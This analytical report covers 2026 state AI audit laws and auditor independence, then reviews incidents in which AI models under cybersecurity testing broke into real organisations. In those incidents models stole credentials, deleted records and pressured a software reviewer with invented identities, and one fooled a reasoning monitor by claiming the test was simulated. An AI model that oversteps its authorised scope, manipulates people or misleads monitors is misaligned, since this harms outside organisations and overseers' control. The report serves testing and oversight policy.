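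Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether its internal controls work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, explaining any redactions as far as it safely can.

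The auditor doesn't have to test the model itself. Developers must separately describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much these evaluators were involved before a release. The independence clause doesn't cover these evaluators, so Irregular could keep testing OpenAI's models as it does now. The clause would apply only if Irregular also wanted to be OpenAI's auditor.

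The Illinois General Assembly also left "financial interest" undefined. Shares in the other party surely count, and the fee for the audit is expressly allowed. A large contract for other work might count. A shared investor seems not to count, because the wording mentions only interests that the developer and auditor have in each other.

Who could qualify as an auditor was contentious from the start. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in an early draft to stop his next-door neighbour from being one. Amendments then clarified who could do the work, and the final law requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, a technology industry group, remained worried about how much the bill would leave to private actors. An auditor's independence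 from the developer doesn't resolve that concern, because an independent auditor can still have poor judgment.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. These are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The published report may matter more. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that an audit could show regulators their weaknesses and become evidence in court. A developer that takes this warning seriously will have a stronger motive to seek a lenient auditor than it has ever had to seek a lenient tester.

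California enacted two AI laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to have an audit. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations may charge the developers they assess reasonable market rates. They must report changes in their funding every year, and they can lose the designation over a conflict of interest. The agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in who is fit to assess them. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a flexible framework. Developers' main reason to use it may be that a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from their model, although the audit won't decide the case.

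The other California law, AB 1405, has the most detailed independence test. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows how the legislature weakened the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids people to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish. A person who had material responsibility at a developer for the matters under audit must still wait 12 months before auditing them.

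The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page pledge. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of findings. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, gives no detailed standards for what the auditor must test and names no auditors. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

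Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed at a later meeting to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The White House statement that Reuters summarised didn't name any company's auditor. The hiring deadline is only about three months after the accord, so a developer will be tempted to choose a firm that already has its contracts, security clearance and trust.

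Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for longer and see more than ordinary testers. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. METR now has this role at Anthropic, but it is unclear who has it at OpenAI. California cannot make any designations until it has written its criteria, and Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so METR's appointment is the only one under any of these schemes that can be examined yet.

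### California's test applied to four testers

AB 1405 covers audits of controls that state law requires, so it wouldn't apply to most of the work that Irregular, Gray Swan, Scale and METR do today. None of them is known to be seeking registration. AB 1405's test is still useful for comparing them because it covers more than share ownership. The table applies the test's two main clauses to each tester and a developer with which it has close ties.

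| | No interest or relationship likely to impair judgment | No auditing of its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, auditing OpenAI | Doubtful: OpenAI buys other services, but their share of Irregular's income is not known | Not known: Irregular helps developers train and protect models, but which models is not public |
| Gray Swan, auditing OpenAI | Probably fails: its chief scientist is an OpenAI director | Not known: depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards include Gray Swan's products |
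| Scale AI, auditing Meta | Fails: Meta owns 49% | Not known: depends on whether the audit covers safety training that used Scale's data |
| METR, auditing Anthropic | Probably passes: no fees, but free use of models, and its donors' shareholdings are not known | Probably passes: METR reviews safeguards and isn't known to build them |

The law also limits job-seeking during an audit and the use of the developer's recent employees. Compliance with these rules cannot be assessed, because none of the four has named a team for such an audit.

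Irregular is the hardest firm to assess. The law doesn't count reasonable payment for the audit against an auditor, but it makes no such exception for other contracts, and a firm that earned a third of its income from OpenAI's other projects would struggle to look objective. Nevo told Globes in September that Irregular was improving models' defensive capabilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". An auditor also can't assess a control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the same client, so if Irregular built part of OpenAI's protection against hackers, it couldn't audit that part.

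Irregular's SOLVE scoring method should be less of a problem. The clause forbids building a method for a particular developer, but Irregular didn't build SOLVE for one and released it for anyone to use. Sequoia Capital says that Anthropic used SOLVE in vetting Claude 4 and that the British government uses it in its own work. The "compliance standards and roadmaps" that Sequoia says Irregular creates for customers are more troubling, because an auditor would check whether the customer had followed them.

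Whether Gray Swan would qualify as independent depends almost entirely on the client. Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board wouldn't prevent the firm from auditing Anthropic, though its sales to Anthropic might. Keeping Kolter off the team probably wouldn't be enough for an audit of OpenAI under California's rule, which applies to the audit firm as well as the individual auditors. Illinois's narrower rule might allow that audit, since a directorship isn't obviously a financial interest of one company in the other. Scale would fail both states' tests as an auditor of Meta. It might also have trouble auditing Google or OpenAI, because a company nearly half owned by their competitor could gain from being too harsh.

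METR does best, but its new role at Anthropic could cause trouble under SB 813, which will require the state to consider whether an evaluator has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. Six people who use Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal systems clearly depend on it, but they can also see far more than an outside tester. If the state reads the clause strictly, it will exclude the evaluators with the best view of a developer's controls. A sensible reading would allow evaluators to use the developer's computers and would focus on who decides what they investigate and write.

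The first compulsory audits may go to large accountancy firms instead of specialist testers. California treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's own code, and the large firms already have procedures for handling conflicts of interest. They lack experts on frontier models, but Illinois lets auditors hire such experts, so an accountancy firm could sign the report and bring in specialists from Irregular or Gray Swan for the technical work. Illinois's ban on financial interests applies to the auditor that the developer retains, while the specialists that the auditor hires need only have their conflicts disclosed in the report.

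## The test failures of 2026 and what they show about commercial testing

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests built by Irregular. Irregular had meant to seal the tests off from the internet, but a configuration error left some of them connected. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their instructions that there was no internet access, so a model that found a real company online could mistake it for part of the exercise.

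The break-ins went unnoticed for months, until a separate failure at OpenAI brought them to light. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its tests and entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its old test records on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then told its other affected customers.

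| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer learned of them | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July; a fourth incident on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Notice from Irregular, date not stated | 5 August |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September |

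Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google said it had kept quiet because no damage had occurred, and that it compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look.

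Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates all the break-ins to May and says Irregular informed the developers. Anthropic's account differs on both points and is the better source because Anthropic holds the records. Who informed whom matters for judging Irregular, because a customer found the problem and Irregular didn't.

### What the models did to outsiders

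In the most serious case Anthropic found, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in its September follow-up that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model got into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

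The other developers have revealed less. OpenAI said that its model had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and that Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blames Irregular's misconfiguration and gives almost no detail about the victim. Google's model entered three companies' systems. Google says the model caused no damage and withdrew after identifying the companies as real.

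These disclosures add up to nine cases but probably fewer than nine organisations, because Irregular says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same domain. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Other intrusions could therefore have gone unnoticed too.

### One run in 23,500

Anthropic first examined 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found break-ins in six of them, or one run in 23,501. Testers run models so often that even events this rare become likely. If each run carried that risk independently, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in, and 100,000 runs would have almost a 99% chance.

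The figure also understates how dangerous a badly isolated test is, because it counts all the runs, including those with little chance of going wrong. A model that can solve its task inside the simulated network is unlikely to look elsewhere. In the runs that went wrong, the connection was open and the model had often failed to reach its intended target. If, hypothetically, only 600 of the 141,006 runs combined these conditions, the rate for such runs would be one in 100.

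Anthropic has since run a test closer to the relevant risk, a simulated hacking exercise with a faulty setup in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The conditions were deliberately difficult, and a model may behave differently in a simulation, so 80% isn't an estimate for ordinary tests. But it shows that the average over 141,006 runs reveals little about the worst ones.

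The count was also incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records from runs that also had internet access, and it found the January incident there in August. SecurityWeek named Irregular as the builder of that test too. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the batch, so nobody outside the company can calculate a corrected rate for the seven known runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as severe. This makes it unlikely that many such cases involving Anthropic's models remain undiscovered, but it isn't evidence about the other three developers.

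### Irregular's explanation

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August, attributes the customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. The company had fixed the issue before the first disclosure. In the scenario, the model helps a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, and their background check missed that somebody already owned the matching web domain. In a handful of runs, models left the simulation and attacked the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

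In November, Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in London that a misunderstanding had kept his company from setting up the isolation controls as intended. Bloomberg reported that human error and time pressure were to blame. Lahav called the repair straightforward and said Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day of the discovery, because Anthropic's first known incident was in January and Irregular didn't hear of any until late July.

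Irregular's post deals almost entirely with the incident that depended on a shared company name. Anthropic says that this was true of only one of its first three incidents, and that each involved a different fictional scenario. One scenario therefore can't explain every case, although a single configuration error could well do so.

Security specialists criticized Irregular sharply. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash: a human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is built. Rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly address only the last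 of these. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought that a testing company should have worked out how to monitor its tests before selling them.

Most of this criticism is fair. Irregular gave no total, no dates and no way for outsiders to check its improvements. The Record was wrong to write that the post didn't say whether Irregular's victims had been notified. Irregular also reasonably pointed out that monitoring software designed to detect attacks will constantly raise the alarm when the model's job is to attack something.

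Irregular's silence about Google is harder to defend. On 7 August, a spokesperson declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By then Irregular had already warned Google. The day before, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, so the question was obvious. Irregular may have been contractually bound to keep the secret. But in the summary of its August post, it wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, and Google did not do so until September.

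### How much the models were to blame

Anthropic now thinks that Claude showed biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that let it carry on, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. In July it had described the incidents as nearer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' training, but it withdrew that reading in September after a longer investigation. If its current view is right, Irregular and its customers could not have fixed the whole problem by closing the open connection.

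Some of the evidence for this comes from replays of the incidents. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 at particular points in its run and changed what it could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by luck in the run described in July's report.

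Anthropic had an interest in blaming its supplier, and its revised account is more credible because it went against that interest. Irregular maintained in August that the shared-name incident revealed nothing notable about any model's behaviour. But in a New York Times feature carried by The Indian Express, Lahav said the models had compounded his company's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. The error and the models' behaviour were probably both necessary causes, since a sealed test would have contained the models and a more cautious model would have stopped at the first real company it met.

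### A government test and an in-house test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a failure within days of Anthropic's discovery. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks and had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

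The government's count and Anthropic's measure different things, so the nearly 2,000-fold difference between them does not mean that the government's tests were that much more dangerous.

| | Anthropic's first review | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs counted | 6 | 10 |
| Raw rate | 0.004% | 8.2% |
| What counted | Entering an organisation's real systems | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet, even a failed one |
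| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs that went wrong | Open on purpose in every run |
| Tests covered | Cybersecurity tests of many kinds | One challenge on two simulated networks |

By Anthropic's stricter measure, AISI may have had no failures, since it doesn't describe any completed break-in of that kind. This wouldn't show that its tests were safer, because 122 runs are too few. Even if one run in 50 led to a break-in, there would be about an 8.5% chance of none in 122 runs (0.98¹²²).

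The rate of bad runs also depends on which models are tested. Nine of the ten bad runs came from Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. A tester who used Mythos 5 in fewer runs would have reported a much lower rate with the same precautions. AISI had also set the task up wrongly in some runs, so that it appeared to the model to have no permitted solution, but some of the correctly prepared runs went bad as well.

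OpenAI's failure was of a third kind. OpenAI ran its test in a highly isolated environment where the models could reach only a service for installing software, but they broke out through previously unknown flaws and obtained the test's solutions from Hugging Face's systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly warns against treating this failure like the misconfigured tests. Checking that Irregular's connection was closed would have prevented the break-ins in its tests, while OpenAI needed stronger isolation. No useful rate exists for this case because OpenAI's account covers one incident and doesn't count comparable runs.

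### Was the commercial form to blame?

A company, a government institute and a developer's own staff all failed to contain models in 2026, so the pursuit of profit can't explain all the failures. They also shared some weaknesses. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, which should have given a live monitor plenty of time to detect that a supposedly sealed test was online.

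Commerce most plausibly contributed to the failures through time pressure. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. A company that needs the fee may find it hard to ask OpenAI or Google for another day to check the setup. But the nonprofit SecureBio was also rushed when it tested GPT-6 Astra, so the hurry comes at least partly from the developers' release schedules. It isn't known whether Irregular ever asked for more time.

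Sharing a supplier also meant that one error exposed four competing developers, because they all used the same company's tests. If each had built its own, they would probably have made different mistakes at different times. But the shared supplier also spread the warning. OpenAI knew two days after Anthropic told Irregular, and Google heard at about the same time. Developers that test alone have less reason to tell their rivals about an embarrassing fault.

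The company and the government differed most in what they disclosed. AISI's own security team detected the problem, contained it within about an hour and published the number of runs, the models and the causes about a week later. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised the lessons AISI had drawn. Irregular left its customers to disclose the break-ins one at a time, and Google stayed silent for seven weeks. The paymaster view would predict roughly this behavior from a tester that could lose a customer by revealing that customer's secrets.

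All four customers were free to blame Irregular by name, and they did. Irregular couldn't easily defend itself in detail without discussing their unreleased models, so confidential contracts can hurt a tester as well as protect it.

Poor disclosure is common, however, and not limited to companies that sell tests. Manifold, which sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, examined 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and the root cause was fully disclosed in only 24% of cases. Google took at least 110 days to disclose its May incidents. Anthropic took about eight months to disclose the January one, though it disclosed its first three within a week of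 finding them. Manifold's median makes Irregular's conduct look less unusual.

### Consequences up to December 2026

Irregular seems to have kept its customers. Globes reported that OpenAI and Anthropic said in August they were still working with the company, and OpenAI included Irregular's results in the system card for Astra the following month. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo claimed in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He had a strong incentive to say this because investors were considering a valuation of $1.5 billion, but no report of a departing customer was found.

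A developer that keeps using Irregular doesn't necessarily approve of its work. If it dismissed the firm, it would lose a supplier that already knew its models and would have few replacements. Globes, citing CNBC, described Irregular as one of a small number of organisations capable of advanced cyber testing, along with METR and Apollo Research. Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research, who competes with Irregular in studying AI hacking, told The New York Times that such companies were needed but that testers should have better safeguards. The developers' dependence on scarce specialists may protect a tester from punishment for a harsh report, which the paymaster view tends to leave out, but it can equally protect a careless tester.

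It is unclear whether the authorities are investigating Irregular. In August The Record reported that the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that nobody had said publicly whether regulators had been notified. Google later said it had informed federal authorities and the three companies.

Independent reviews are easier to establish. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's records and to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic's announced terms don't mention access to Irregular's systems or staff. AISI said it also intended to have METR review its case. On 23 October Anthropic published an internal review of the AISI incident and reported that it had been very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even by telling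 the model that it was dealing with real people (Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026)).

Testing practice changed more quickly. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions, which it asked all these testers to accept. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, and watch the run with a monitor that can end it. Anthropic wants testers to stop stating limits as facts about the environment and phrase them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a stated fact proves false, the model may treat everything it sees as simulated, but an instruction still applies if the model turns out to have internet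 access.

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded human review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. AISI is building finer controls on network traffic and will require a justification each time it opens a test to the internet. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation and stopping rules.

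None of them has given up internet access altogether. Lahav and AISI both argue that controlled access can be the best way to test some models, since real attackers use the internet and a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic allows exceptions when it can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope, but its own experience shows that this is hard to do. When it tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, the one that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A separate set of live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

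SC Media's commentary also proposes changing the contracts so that a customer can find out, months after a test, whether it ran on a configuration that later proved faulty. The tester would have to record the setup for every run. With such records, Anthropic wouldn't have had to rely on a search that missed a batch of its tests, and Irregular could have worked out how many runs were exposed to the internet, including those where nothing went wrong.
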